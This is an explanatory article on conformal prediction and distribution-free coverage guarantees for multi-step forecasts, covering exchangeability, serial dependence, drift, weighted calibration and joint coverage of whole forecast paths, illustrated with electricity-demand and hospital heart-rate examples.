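# Conformal and distribution-free coverage guarantees for multi-step forecasts

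## What does a coverage guarantee promise for a forecast?

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a forecast into a set of possible outcomes, usually an interval, with a stated probability of containing the actual outcome. It works with any forecaster, from a regression line to a neural network, and sets the interval's width from that forecaster's past errors. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) traces the method to papers that Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and colleagues published in the late 1990s. Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced split conformal prediction, the version most people now use, in 2002.

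A prediction set "covers" an outcome if it contains that outcome. The meaning of "90% coverage" is fairly clear for a single prediction but ambiguous for a forecast that spans many days. It may refer to one of the days, all of them together, an average over years of forecasts, or days that resemble the current one. A method that guarantees one of these kinds of coverage does not necessarily guarantee the others.

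### The procedure, on a week of electricity demand

Suppose a utility forecasts electricity demand every Sunday evening for each of the next seven days. Sunday evening is the forecast origin, $t$. The lead time $h$ is the number of days from the origin to the forecast day, so Wednesday has lead time 3. The horizon $H$ is the longest lead time, here 7. The metered demand is $y_{t+h}$, and the forecast of it made at $t$ is $\hat y_{t+h|t}$. We first consider only Wednesday.

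Split conformal prediction then has four steps.

1. Fit the forecaster on an early stretch of the record and freeze it.
2. Take $n$ later Sundays that played no part in the fitting. These are the calibration set. For each one, compute a score that measures how badly the forecast missed, such as the absolute error $|y_{t+3}-\hat y_{t+3|t}|$.
3. Choose the miscoverage level $\alpha$, the probability of a miss that the user will tolerate. Sort the scores from small to large and take the one in position $k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call it $\hat q$.
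4. For tonight's forecast, issue the set of all demand values whose score would be at most $\hat q$. With the absolute error as score, this is the interval $\hat y_{t+3|t}\pm\hat q$.

With 99 calibration Sundays and $\alpha=0.1$, the position is $\lceil 100\times 0.9\rceil=90$. If the 90th smallest error is 38 gigawatt-hours and tonight's forecast for Wednesday is 800, the utility issues the interval from 762 to 838.

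The "+1" in step 3 changes nothing at $n=99$, but it matters at $n=20$. A plain 90% quantile would use the 18th smallest error and cover 18 times in 21, or 86%. The formula uses the 19th and covers 19 times in 21, or 90.5%. With eight calibration cases or fewer, the formula gives position $n+1$, but there are only $n$ scores, so the convention is to set $\hat q$ to infinity. This is reasonable because eight errors are too few to guarantee 90% coverage with a finite interval without further assumptions.

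The user chooses the score, and the choice matters a lot in practice. The absolute error gives an interval of the same width every week, although demand is probably harder to forecast in a heat wave than in a mild April. Dividing the error by an estimate of the current week's noise gives wider intervals in noisier weeks. The coverage guarantee holds for either score, and even for a useless one. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) points out that if the scores are pure noise, the prediction set becomes a random sample of the possible outcomes, just large enough to reach the target coverage.

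### Why the 90th smallest error is enough

The proof relies on one assumption, exchangeability. A list of random quantities is exchangeable if reordering it leaves its joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled deck. Exchangeable quantities may depend on each other, but the dependence cannot vary with their positions in the list.

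Let $S_1,\dots,S_{99}$ be the calibration scores and let $S_{100}$ be the score that Wednesday's forecast will receive. Assume that no two scores tie. By construction, the interval contains Wednesday's demand exactly when $S_{100}\le\hat q$, where $\hat q$ is the 90th smallest of the other 99 scores. This happens exactly when $S_{100}$ is among the 90 smallest of all 100 scores. The argument so far uses only counting, not probability, and holds for any hundred distinct numbers.

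Now suppose that the 100 scores are exchangeable. Then the newest score is equally likely to hold each of the 100 ranks, and the chance that its rank is 90 or lower is 90/100. For general $n$, with $C$ for the prediction set,

$$P(y_{t+h}\in C)=P(\text{rank of }S_{n+1}\le k)=\frac{k}{n+1}\ \ge\ 1-\alpha .$$

Rounding up in the definition of $k$ adds at most $1/(n+1)$ to the coverage, so it makes the interval only slightly conservative. Ties can only raise the coverage further.

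The argument uses exchangeability only to show that the new score's rank is uniform. The scores must be exchangeable, which is why the utility had to hold some Sundays back from training. A forecaster tends to fit its training data too closely, so its errors there would be smaller than its error next Wednesday, and the new score would rank high too often. A subtler problem arises if the utility has two finished forecasters, picks the one with the smaller squared error over the 99 calibration Sundays, and then calibrates on those same Sundays. That forecaster was chosen for its small errors on the 99 old cases but not on the new one, so the guarantee no longer holds. This mistake is easy to make, and Angelopoulos and colleagues set it as an exercise.

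Time order can also break the symmetry, since one cold spell can spoil the forecasts for two Sundays in a row. Simulations in *Predictive inference for time series* (Barber and Pananjady, 2025) show that serially dependent errors lower the coverage of split conformal intervals below the target.

### What one calibration set delivers

The 90% in the proof is marginal coverage, which averages over random variation in Wednesday's demand and over which 99 Sundays ended up in the calibration set. But the utility has only one calibration set, and it will probably keep using those 38 gigawatt-hours for months. If the 99 Sundays happened to be calm, its intervals will be too narrow every week.

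If the scores are independent draws from one continuous distribution, the distribution of the realised coverage is known exactly. Let $F(s)$ be the probability that a new score is at most $s$. Once the calibration set is fixed, the realised coverage is $F(\hat q)$. Applying $F$ to a random score gives a uniform number between 0 and 1, so $F(\hat q)$ is distributed like the 90th smallest of 99 independent uniform numbers, which is Beta(90, 10). In general, when $\hat q$ is the $k$th smallest of $n$ scores, the distribution is Beta($k$, $n+1-k$). Angelopoulos and Bates credit the result to Vovk.

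The mean of Beta(90, 10) is 0.90, as the proof requires. Its variance is $0.9\times0.1/101$, so the standard deviation is about 0.03. About 46% of calibration sets leave the utility with realised coverage below 90%, about 6% leave it below 85%, and roughly one in 370 leaves it below 80%. These are binomial probabilities, because $F(\hat q)$ falls below a given level exactly when at least 90 of the 99 uniform numbers do. Angelopoulos and colleagues also give a simpler bound, $e^{-2n\Delta^2}$, on the probability that coverage falls short by $\Delta$ or more. For $\Delta=0.05$ and $n=99$ the bound is 61%, ten times the true probability, so the Beta distribution is the better choice when a computer is available.

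*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) makes the same distinction: the marginal guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, and the lower tail determines how often a user draws a bad calibration set. A user who worries about the tail can collect more data. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 calibration cases, which typically puts realised coverage between 88% and 92%, and *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) inverts the Beta distribution to find the calibration size for any stated confidence. The utility would need nineteen years to collect a thousand Sundays, but it can instead accept wider intervals by using a larger score from the list it has. With the 94th smallest error in place of the 90th, realised coverage is at least 90% for about 94% of calibration sets, compared with only 88% of sets for the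 93rd.

These figures require independent draws, not just exchangeable ones. Suppose we write 100 different errors on cards, shuffle them, and deal 99 as the calibration set. The cards are exchangeable, so the last error falls within the threshold 90% of the time. But because the deck is fixed, the 99 dealt cards determine the last one. Coverage given the calibration set is therefore either 0 or 1, and does not follow a Beta distribution.

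Marques (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, obtains an exact distribution for exchangeable data. This does not contradict the point above, because his result concerns the fraction covered in a batch of future cases, where calibration and future cases together form one exchangeable sequence. As the batch grows indefinitely, that fraction converges to a value with the same Beta distribution. The limit does not apply to the deck of 100, which has only one card left to deal.

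The batch version is also the one an auditor needs. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) shows that, for independent data, the observed fraction follows a Beta-Binomial distribution, which accounts for random variation in both the calibration set and the finite test record. With 99 Wednesdays for calibration and the next 52 for testing, the standard deviation is about 5 percentage points, so a year with 43 hits out of 52 (83%) is not a sign of a fault.

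### Five kinds of coverage

To extend the procedure from Wednesday to the whole week, we can repeat it for each lead time, with separate errors and a separate threshold. Sabashvili (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting*, calls this multi-step split conformal prediction. Under exchangeability, it gives **per-lead-time coverage**, meaning that each day's interval, taken alone, has a 90% chance of containing that day's demand.

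**Joint coverage** is the probability that all seven days fall inside their intervals. Seven separate 90% guarantees constrain it only loosely. If the misses on all seven days always come in the same weeks, joint coverage is 90%. If they are independent, it is $0.9^7$, about 48%. In the worst case, no week has more than one miss, and joint coverage drops to 30%. A utility that orders fuel on Sunday for the whole week, and could run short because of one bad day, needs joint coverage and would be badly misled by the daily 90% figure.

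**Long-run coverage** is the fraction of prediction sets that contain their outcomes as the number of forecasts grows. Online methods aim for it by widening the sets after misses and narrowing them after hits. Some of these guarantees hold for any sequence of outcomes, so they don't require exchangeability, but they are weaker in that they don't give a probability that any particular set will contain its outcome. For example, a method that repeatedly issues nine infinitely wide intervals and then an empty one has 90% long-run coverage.

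A **time-uniform guarantee** holds at all monitoring times at once. Suppose a manager tests each week's new results and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm per test. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%, even when the forecaster is sound. The 5% figure applies to a week fixed in advance, but the manager stops at whichever week looks worst. A time-uniform statement about the forecaster's miss rate, for example, has a 95% chance of being true at every week of the record together, so the guarantee still applies when the manager chooses the week after seeing the results.

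**Conditional coverage** is coverage given the situation in which the utility makes the forecast. Angelopoulos and Bates illustrate how it differs from marginal coverage with an example of two groups of people, which also applies to demand. If nine weeks in ten are ordinary and one is a heat wave, a method that always covers in ordinary weeks and always misses in heat waves, when the grid is under strain, still has 90% marginal coverage.

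Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, for a few known groups, setting a separate threshold for each group restores the guarantee within it. Each group then needs enough calibration data of its own. If only seven of the 99 calibration Sundays came before heat waves, the heat-wave interval at 90% is infinite. For a continuous feature such as temperature, no method can give useful intervals with exact conditional coverage at every value unless it assumes more about the data. A method can get exact 90% coverage at every value by issuing an infinite interval with probability 90% and an empty set otherwise, but those intervals aren't useful.

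| Coverage | What is random | What it averages over | What a user may conclude about the forecast issued today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-lead-time | The calibration scores and the outcome at one lead time | Calibration sets and outcomes | Wednesday's interval comes from a procedure that succeeds at least 90% of the time on Wednesdays; the week as a whole may do much worse |
| Joint | The calibration data and the whole path from lead time 1 to $H$ | Calibration sets and paths | The procedure keeps all seven days inside at least 90% of the time |
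| Long-run | Possibly nothing; the outcomes may form any sequence | The dates on which forecasts come due | No probability for today's set, only that misses approach 10% over many forecasts |
| Time-uniform | The whole stream of data | Possible histories of the stream, each taken as a whole | The monitored statement is as reliable today as on any other day, even if the user picked today because the record looked bad |
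| Conditional | The outcome and the calibration data, with today's situation held fixed | Cases in the same situation as today's | At least 90% for a week like this one |

Published results can also obscure these distinctions. Sabashvili tested several methods on more than 3,000 monthly sales series with a 12-month horizon and reported which reached 90% coverage. This figure is an average over the twelve lead times within each series and then across series. A method could reach it with 97% coverage at short lead times and 83% at long ones, so 90% average coverage does not establish 90% coverage at each lead time, let alone joint coverage.

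### What "distribution-free" means

Statisticians call conformal prediction distribution-free because the bound holds whatever the distribution of the individual cases. It holds even if the errors are skewed, heavy-tailed or lumpy, the forecaster is wrong about everything, and the calibration set is small. By contrast, the textbook interval from a time-series model multiplies an estimated standard deviation by a factor from the normal curve. Its coverage is right if the model and the normal curve are right, but is otherwise unknown in general. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) explains that, once the predictor is fixed, conformal coverage depends on whether the calibration and test scores are exchangeable rather than on whether the predictive model is correct.

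A distribution-free coverage guarantee does not limit the interval's width. A bad forecaster makes large errors, which give a large $\hat q$ and an interval that is valid but too wide to be useful. The guarantee also does not mean that the interval will be better than a model-based one. In Sabashvili's benchmark, the normal-curve intervals also reached the 90% target. On a score that penalises both width and misses, they came second, behind multi-step split conformal prediction but ahead of an online conformal method. Relying on the model does little harm when it roughly fits. The conformal guarantee is useful when the model does not fit and the user cannot tell.

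"Distribution-free" guarantees still need assumptions. Exchangeability allows the errors to have any distribution but restricts how they may depend on one another and on time. Last Sunday's error, for example, must be no better a guide to tonight's than an error from two years ago. Forecasters don't assume this of electricity demand itself, which is why they look at last week's figures.

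## Why do time series break the exchangeability assumption, and how much coverage is lost?

The coverage proof for split conformal prediction assumes that the newest score is equally likely to hold any rank among all the scores. This assumption can fail in a time series because the errors depend on each other, the forecaster uses recent observations, or the process changes over time. A longer calibration record reduces the coverage loss from the first two causes, but if the process is changing, it may only add outdated errors.

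### Dependence, memory and drift

Suppose the utility wants only an upper limit on Wednesday's demand, so its score is the signed error, demand minus forecast, and that these errors follow a random walk, where each error equals the previous one plus a fresh symmetric shock. A random walk tends to reach its extremes near the ends of a record, and the newest error is at one end, so it is the largest of 100 errors about 5.7% of the time, compared with 1% under exchangeability. In a long record, the newest error is in the top tenth about 20% of the time, by the arcsine law for random walks, so a nominal 90% limit covers demand only about 80% of the time.

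Forecast errors rarely wander this badly, because a forecaster can use last week's error to correct its next forecast. Coverage depends on the dependence among the scores, which can be much weaker than the dependence in the data. Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues (2022), in *Split Conformal Prediction for Dependent Data*, tested the method on an autoregressive series, in which each value is a fixed multiple $\phi$ of the one before plus independent noise. They forecast the series with boosted regression trees that used the last eleven values. With a 90% target, coverage stayed above 89% for $\phi$ up to 0.99, then fell to 81% at 0.999 and 77% at 0.9999. For moderate $\phi$, the forecaster removes most of the dependence and leaves errors close to independent noise. A shock takes about 69 steps to fade by half when $\phi$ is 0.99 and about 6,900 steps when it is 0.9999, so at the extreme the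 series probably reached levels that were absent from the training data.

The forecaster can also make errors dependent when the data are independent. Suppose weekly demand figures are independent and the utility forecasts each one with the previous one. Neighbouring errors then share a demand figure, so they are correlated. Barber and Pananjady point out that exchangeable data do not give exchangeable scores once the forecaster has memory, so the classical theory doesn't cover an autoregressive forecaster even on independent data. Under their bound, a forecaster that uses the last $L$ of $n$ independent observations loses at most $L/(n-L+1)$ in coverage. For $L=4$, the maximum loss is 4.2 percentage points with 99 observations and 0.4 with 999.

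Drift is a change in the distribution itself. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) predicted electricity transfers between two Australian states over two and a half years. They used full conformal prediction, a variant that refits the forecaster instead of holding data back. With a 90% target, coverage was 85.2%, and it rose to 89.9% when they shuffled the same data at random. Shuffling removes serial dependence as well as drift, so this comparison alone can't show which one lowered coverage. But most of the shortfall occurred in the middle of the record, when transfers were noisier, which suggests drift. Drift makes intervals miss too often when errors grow over time, because the old scores are too small, and makes intervals too wide when errors shrink.

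### What lead time adds

A utility that issues a seven-day forecast every Sunday never has two forecasts covering the same day. If it issues one every evening instead, the forecasts overlap, and the same event can affect several of them. For example, a heat wave that arrives on Thursday causes errors in both Sunday's forecast for the following Sunday and Monday's forecast for the following Monday.

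A simple model shows how strong this overlap is. Let demand follow a random walk with independent daily shocks $\varepsilon$. The best forecast is then today's value, and its error at lead time $h$ is

$$e_{t+h|t}=\varepsilon_{t+1}+\varepsilon_{t+2}+\dots+\varepsilon_{t+h}.$$

At a lead time of $h$ days, the errors of forecasts made $k$ days apart share $h-k$ shocks if $k<h$, and their correlation is $1-k/h$. The correlation is zero from $k=h$ onwards. At a lead time of seven days, the errors of forecasts made on consecutive evenings have a correlation of 6/7.

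The cut-off after lag $h-1$ does not require a random walk. If a forecast is the conditional mean given everything known at its origin $t$, nothing known at $t$ can predict its error. The utility already knows the error of the forecast it issued at $t-h$, so the two errors must be uncorrelated. Forecasts that are not the conditional mean may have errors that stay correlated at longer lags. Uncorrelated errors can still be dependent. In a stormy season, for example, large errors may follow large errors for months, even if their signs are unpredictable.

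Because of the overlap, $n$ scores carry less information than $n$ independent ones. In the random-walk model at $h=7$, the average of 99 nightly errors is about as variable as the average of 14 independent errors. The conformal threshold is affected somewhat less, because exceedances of a high threshold are less strongly correlated than the errors themselves. The utility could restore independence in this model by keeping only every seventh score, but that leaves 15 of the 99. The 90% interval then has to use the largest of the 15, so it covers 15 times in 16, but its width depends entirely on the worst evening.

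He and Yang (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting*, measure overlap by $D$, the span of the window of observations used to compute a score. Their bound on the calibration error contains a term of order $\sqrt{D/n}$, and a series of $N$ observations yields only $N-D$ usable scores. The span grows with the forecaster's memory and, for a joint region over the whole path, with the horizon. The span is a worst-case measure, since He and Yang show that two scoring rules with the same span can differ in how accurately anyone can calibrate them.

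Lead time also delays the scores. The newest seven-day error the utility can compute tonight is from the forecast it issued a week ago. Wang and Hyndman (2026), in *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting*, build this delay into their procedure and calibrate each lead time separately, because the error variance of a good forecast generally rises with lead time, or at least doesn't fall. If the errors are stationary, the delay does little harm, and in the random-walk model it even ensures that tonight's error shares no shocks with any calibration score. Under drift the delay is harmful, because even the newest calibration score comes from a forecast issued $h$ steps earlier.

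### The switch coefficient

Barber and Pananjady measure departure from exchangeability by cutting a series into two runs and switching their order. Take ten scores in time order, and compare these two lists:

$$(S_1,\dots,S_5\;|\;S_8,S_9,S_{10})\qquad\text{and}\qquad(S_6,\dots,S_{10}\;|\;S_1,S_2,S_3).$$

Each list has a run of five consecutive scores, then a break, then a run of three. The left list ends with the newest score, $S_{10}$, and the right list ends with an old one, $S_3$.

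Suppose the series is stationary, meaning that all stretches of the same length have the same distribution. Then the two runs of five have the same distribution, and so do the two runs of three. The distributions of the two lists can differ only in the dependence between their runs. The later run comes second in the left list and first in the right. In both lists, two scores are missing between the runs in time, so if dependence lasts no more than two steps, the runs are independent and the lists have the same distribution.

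In general there are $n$ calibration scores and the new one. Delete $\tau$ scores, let the run after the break have length $k$, and write $\Psi_{k,\tau}$ for the total variation distance between the two lists. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, so it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. When $k$ is too large to leave room for two runs, both lists are single stretches of consecutive scores, and under stationarity their distance is zero. The switch coefficient $\bar\Psi_\tau$ is the average of $\Psi_{k,\tau}$ over $k=1,\dots,n+1$. The coverage bound is

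$$P(\text{outcome in }C)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha-\min_{\tau}\left\{\frac{\tau}{n+1}+\bar\Psi_\tau\right\}.$$

The proof starts from the fact that the interval contains the outcome exactly when $S_{n+1}$ is at or below the $1-\alpha$ quantile of the full list of $n+1$ scores. Deleting $\tau$ scores and later restoring them shifts the level of that quantile by at most $\tau/(n+1)$. Switching the runs changes the probability that the last entry is at or below the quantile by at most $\Psi_{k,\tau}$. The newest score is therefore at or below the quantile almost as often as $S_k$ is, for every $k$. Averaging over $k$ completes the proof, because at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the entries in any list are at or below its $1-\alpha$ quantile.

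For exchangeable scores the switch coefficient is zero at $\tau=0$, and the bound reduces to the usual guarantee. For a stationary series it is at most $2\beta(\tau)$. The mixing coefficient $\beta(\tau)$ is the total variation distance between the actual joint distribution of the past and the future, with $\tau$ steps deleted between them, and the distribution they would have if they were independent. A series is $\beta$-mixing if this distance goes to zero as the gap grows. Deleting more scores weakens the dependence but increases the loss from the first term. The proof is the only place $\tau$ is used, so the utility never has to choose it or delete any scores.

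Barber and Pananjady tested the bound on a moving-average process of order $m$, in which each error is the sum of the latest $m+1$ independent standard normal shocks. They gave the forecaster the true regression function, so dependence among the errors was the only difficulty. They ran a million trials for each plotted point, and coverage reached the 90% target only at order zero. The loss appeared proportional to $m/n$, the length of the dependence divided by the number of scores.

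This is consistent with the theoretical upper bound on the loss. Errors more than $m$ steps apart share no shocks, so $\beta(m)=0$ and the loss is at most $m/(n+1)$. The random-walk forecast above has the same error process, with $m=h-1$, so for a seven-day forecast the bound is 6 percentage points with 99 scores and 0.6 with 999. This calculation uses scores up to the step before the target, but the latest six are not yet available when a seven-day forecast is made. Treating those six as deleted scores in the same proof nearly doubles the bound, to about 11 points with 99 scores and 1.1 with 999.

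When dependence fades but never vanishes, the calculation requires values of the mixing coefficient $\beta$. He and Yang show that for Gaussian autoregressive errors, the coefficient at a distance of $k$ steps is at most $|\phi|^k/(2\sqrt{1-\phi^2})$. Putting this into the coverage bound with a 90% target gives the following guarantees.

| Autoregressive coefficient of the errors | 99 scores | 999 scores | 9,999 scores |
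|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83.2% | 89.0% | 89.9% |
| 0.9 | 51.3% | 83.9% | 89.2% |

These are lower bounds on coverage, and actual coverage may be well above them. But no general bound in terms of $\beta$ can be much better. Barber and Pananjady construct a stationary series that, with a small probability, climbs steadily from start to finish, so that the newest score is the largest and the interval misses, and otherwise has independent scores. With a 90% target, this series' coverage loss is at least 22% of the maximum the bound allows, so no bound that holds for all stationary mixing series can reduce that maximum by more than a factor of about 4.5. They also prove that if no scores tie, dependence can raise coverage above the target only by a similar amount.

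In split conformal prediction, the calibration scores also depend on the training data, because the calibration period starts right after the training period. The earliest calibration errors may be unusually small, since the forecaster trained on similar days. The proof therefore also deletes the first $\tau_*$ calibration scores. This adds about $\alpha\tau_*/n$ to the coverage loss (a tenth as much per score as the other deletion when $\alpha=0.1$), plus mixing terms for the gap between training and calibration.

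### Why the earlier bound was looser

Oliveira and colleagues had already proved that split conformal prediction works for stationary $\beta$-mixing series, with a coverage loss of order $\sqrt{\tau/n}+\beta(\tau)$, up to logarithmic factors. Barber and Pananjady reduce the $\sqrt{\tau/n}$ term to $\tau/n$. If dependence lasts ten steps and there are 1,000 scores, that term falls from 10% to 1%, ignoring constants.

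The bounds differ because their proofs control different quantities. Oliveira and colleagues require the calibration scores to represent the true score distribution accurately. They split the calibration period into blocks and keep every other block, so that the gaps make the remaining blocks nearly independent. They then apply a concentration inequality, which limits how far an average of independent terms is likely to stray from its mean. That distance is of order $1/\sqrt n$, which is why their bound contains a square root. The bound allows for some coverage loss even when the data are independent. With 1,000 such scores, the basic formula allows a loss of about 6 percentage points and a refined version nearly 4, although the true loss is at most a tenth of a point.

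Marginal coverage doesn't need such accuracy because it is an average over calibration sets, in which thresholds that are too high mostly offset those that are too low. A concentration argument counts the full size of each deviation and doesn't account for this cancellation, while the switching argument works with the average directly.

The realised coverage of a single calibration set still has an error of square-root order, since its standard deviation is roughly $\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)/n}$ even for independent scores. In a second theorem, Oliveira and colleagues show that, with high probability, the fraction of outcomes covered over a whole test period is at least $1-\alpha$ minus a small error. Barber and Pananjady's bound does not replace this result, because it concerns the coverage probability for a single forecast, averaged over calibration sets.

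### Weighting recent errors more heavily

Both mixing bounds assume stationarity, so neither applies when the distribution drifts. Oliveira and colleagues sketch an extension that adds a term to the coverage loss, the total variation distance between the distribution at the test time and that of a randomly chosen calibration case. For a utility whose errors have grown over the years, this term may be large, and collecting more old data won't reduce it.

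Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani propose giving old scores less weight. In their weighted version of split conformal prediction, score $i$ gets a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, which the user must fix without looking at the data. An infinite score with weight 1 stands in for the score of the outcome still to come. The user divides every weight by the total, then takes the smallest threshold such that the scores at or below it hold at least $1-\alpha$ of the weight. Setting every $w_i = 1$ gives the ordinary procedure, including its "+1".

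Let $S$ be the full list of scores, and $S^{(i)}$ the same list after the newest score and score $i$ trade places. With $\tilde w_i$ for the normalised weights, Barber and colleagues prove that

$$P(\text{outcome in }C)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde w_i\,d_{TV}\big(S,S^{(i)}\big).$$

Each term of the penalty measures how much one swap would change the distribution of the data. If the data are exchangeable, no swap changes it, so the penalty is zero for any fixed weights. Weighting the data unnecessarily therefore does not lower the coverage guarantee.

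A common choice of weights is $w_i=\rho^{\,n+1-i}$, which shrinks the weight by a constant factor for each step into the past. Suppose the data are independent but their distribution changes over time. If the distribution moves by at most $\delta$ per step in total variation, the coverage loss is at most $2\delta/(1-\rho)$, which is 2 percentage points for $\rho=0.99$ and $\delta=0.0001$. If the distribution jumped $k$ steps ago and has been stable since, the loss is at most $\rho^k$. With $\rho=0.99$, this is 37 percentage points after 100 steps and 5 after 300.

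A smaller $\rho$ discounts old data faster but leaves less data to calibrate on. At $\rho=0.99$ the weights add up to about 99 however long the record is. At $\rho=0.9$ they add up to less than 9, so the infinite score holds more than a tenth of the total weight and every 90% interval is infinite.

In simulations with a 90% target, Barber and colleagues used $\rho=0.99$ on series of 2,000 points, again with full conformal prediction. Unweighted coverage was 83.5% when the regression coefficients jumped twice and 83.8% when they drifted gradually. Weighting the scores raised coverage to 88.4% and 88.8% but made the intervals about 15% wider. When they also gave recent data more weight in fitting the forecaster, coverage was just above 90% and the intervals were narrower than the unweighted ones. Similarly, on the electricity data, weighting the scores gave 89.0% coverage, and weighting the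 fit as well gave 89.3% with narrower intervals. Much of the benefit under drift seems to come from a forecaster that adapts to recent changes.

The penalty is large for dependent series because swapping the newest score with a much older one puts each among neighbours it does not resemble. Barber and colleagues derive a lower limit on the distance for an autoregressive series. With a coefficient of 0.9, the limit is about 0.49 for every swap except those with quite recent values. If the scores are signed errors that follow this model, the swap bound with equal weights guarantees at most about 41% coverage for a long record. More data doesn't help, and changing the weights can't fix the bound either, because nearly all the old scores carry about the same penalty. For the same errors, the bound from the switch coefficient is 89.2% with 9,999 scores. This bound is higher because switching whole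 runs leaves nearly every score beside its old neighbours, and deleting some scores reduces the effect of the one break that remains.

This is a weakness of the bound more than of the method, because a weighted interval may cover well on dependent data even when the theorem guarantees very little. The penalty can also be small for a dependent series if the forecaster removes the dependence. In one of Barber and colleagues' examples, the inputs to a regression form a time series but the noise is independent, and the distance between the original and swapped residuals shrinks to zero as the series gets longer.

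### Can a user check the assumptions?

Stationarity is the easier assumption to examine. Electricity demand is not stationary because it has daily and seasonal cycles, but a user can bring the scores closer to stationarity by comparing only similar periods. Barber and colleagues kept only the hours between 9 a.m. and noon. Oliveira and colleagues applied split conformal prediction to minute-by-minute prices of the euro, Brent crude and S&P 500 futures, after converting the prices to returns and running the augmented Dickey–Fuller test, a standard test for stationarity. It checks for a random-walk component, so a series whose volatility changes slowly can pass.

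Mixing is harder to check. Oliveira and colleagues call it "more delicate" and rely on earlier findings that the autocorrelation of such returns vanishes quickly. This evidence is indirect at best, because autocorrelation measures only linear relations between pairs of values, while $\beta(\tau)$ compares entire joint distributions of past and future. A user who accepts a family of models can justify mixing more easily, because stationary series from standard autoregressive moving-average models, and from the GARCH models that economists use for changing volatility, have mixing coefficients that fall exponentially. But the user still needs the model's coefficients to calculate the bound, and much of the appeal of conformal prediction was that it avoided such modelling.

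Data alone can't determine $\beta$. When the series that sometimes climbs doesn't climb, a user sees an independent-looking record and can't estimate how likely the climb was, however long the record is. This does no harm in that example, because coverage is correct whenever the climb doesn't happen. A series that behaves well for years and then changes is more dangerous, and its early record may look the same.

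A user can instead measure coverage directly on past data. Oliveira and colleagues did this for every minute of 2021, with a sliding window of 1,000 training points and 500 calibration points, and found coverage slightly below 90% for all three price series. Such a test is probably more informative than estimating $\beta$, but its result applies to future data only if they resemble the test period. Barber and colleagues leave open whether any procedure could establish from a given data set that coverage will hold. Online methods that keep correcting the threshold need neither assumption, but they guarantee only long-run coverage.

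Users don't need to test for overlap between multi-step errors, because they know the lead time. In the random-walk model, with the delay included, a nightly seven-day forecast needs about 1,100 scores before the bound on coverage loss from overlap falls to one percentage point. Collecting those scores takes about three years, which is long enough for demand to drift.

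## How can a whole future path be covered when many similar paths have been recorded?

The utility has only one record of demand, and it cannot shuffle the days, but some forecasters have many records. Suppose a hospital forecasts a patient's heart rate for each of the 24 hours after an operation. It issues all 24 forecasts when the operation ends, so that moment is the forecast origin and $H$ is 24. The patient's path is the 24 actual heart rates. The hospital has complete paths for several hundred earlier patients, and it wants a band that contains the next patient's whole path with probability 90%.

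Stankevičiūtė, Alaa and van der Schaar (2021) showed in *Conformal Time-Series Forecasting* that the ordinary conformal argument works for such data if each path counts as one data point. The patients may well be exchangeable even though the hours within a path are not. If they are, any fixed rule that turns a path and its forecast into one number gives exchangeable scores, however the errors within a path depend on each other. The hospital therefore doesn't have to assume stationarity or mixing, and it avoids the coverage losses that serial dependence caused for a single series.

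### How similar the paths must be

The paths can differ from one another. Some patients may be frail and others robust, with very different heart rates, as long as the next patient comes from the same mixture. Exchangeability fails if the newest path differs systematically from the rest.

Several ordinary practices cause this. If the hospital cuts many 24-hour windows from one patient's recording, those windows resemble each other more than they resemble the next patient's path. If it changes its anaesthetic in June, the paths from May come from a different population than later ones. If it drops every patient who was discharged before hour 24, the guarantee applies only to patients who stay the full day, and the hospital can't identify them when it issues the forecast. The hospital also has to train the forecaster on other patients, for the same reason the utility had to hold back some Sundays.

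Even with many paths, calibration can be difficult when they all cover the same dates. Stankevičiūtė and colleagues forecast daily COVID-19 cases 50 days ahead in local districts of the United Kingdom, using series from the same period. They split the districts at random, which makes the test districts exchangeable with the calibration districts. A health agency could not have done this during the epidemic, because the next 50 days of cases were not yet known in any district. It would have had to calibrate on an earlier period, perhaps from before the wave of infections, so the reported coverage is probably better than the agency would have achieved. This is less of a problem for the hospital, because most earlier patients' paths are complete before the next operation ends.

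### Why separate intervals fail

If the hospital gives each hour its own 90% interval and the misses are independent, all 24 intervals contain the true values with probability $0.9^{24}$, or about 8%. Real errors are rarely independent, since a forecast that is too low at one hour is often too low at the next.

Stankevičiūtė and colleagues measured how much this dependence helps. For white blood cell counts of intensive-care patients, forecast two days ahead, separate 90% intervals had 89% joint coverage, compared with the 81% expected if the steps were independent. For electrical recordings of the brain, forecast ten steps ahead, joint coverage was 59%, compared with 35%. For the COVID-19 series, it was 56% over 50 days, compared with less than 1%. Despite these gains, joint coverage was still far below 90% on the two longer horizons. In the COVID-19 data, coverage on individual days also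 ranged from 78% to 99%, so combining the days was not the only reason joint coverage was low.

### Splitting the miscoverage level

The simplest repair is to make every interval more cautious. If each of the $H$ intervals misses with probability at most $\alpha/H$, then

$$P(\text{some step misses})\ \le\ \sum_{h=1}^{H}P(\text{step }h\text{ misses})\ \le\ H\cdot\frac{\alpha}{H}=\alpha .$$

Statisticians call this the Bonferroni correction. Stankevičiūtė and colleagues applied it to a recurrent neural network, which reads a series one step at a time, and called the result the conformal forecasting RNN (CF-RNN). Their network predicts all $H$ values at once, partly because they consider conditionally independent predictions important for the theory. But the inequality holds without conditional independence for any forecaster, including one that feeds each prediction back in to obtain the next.

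The correction uses a lot of data. At each lead time, the threshold is the score in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha/H)\rceil$, which exists only if

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{H}{\alpha}-1 .$$

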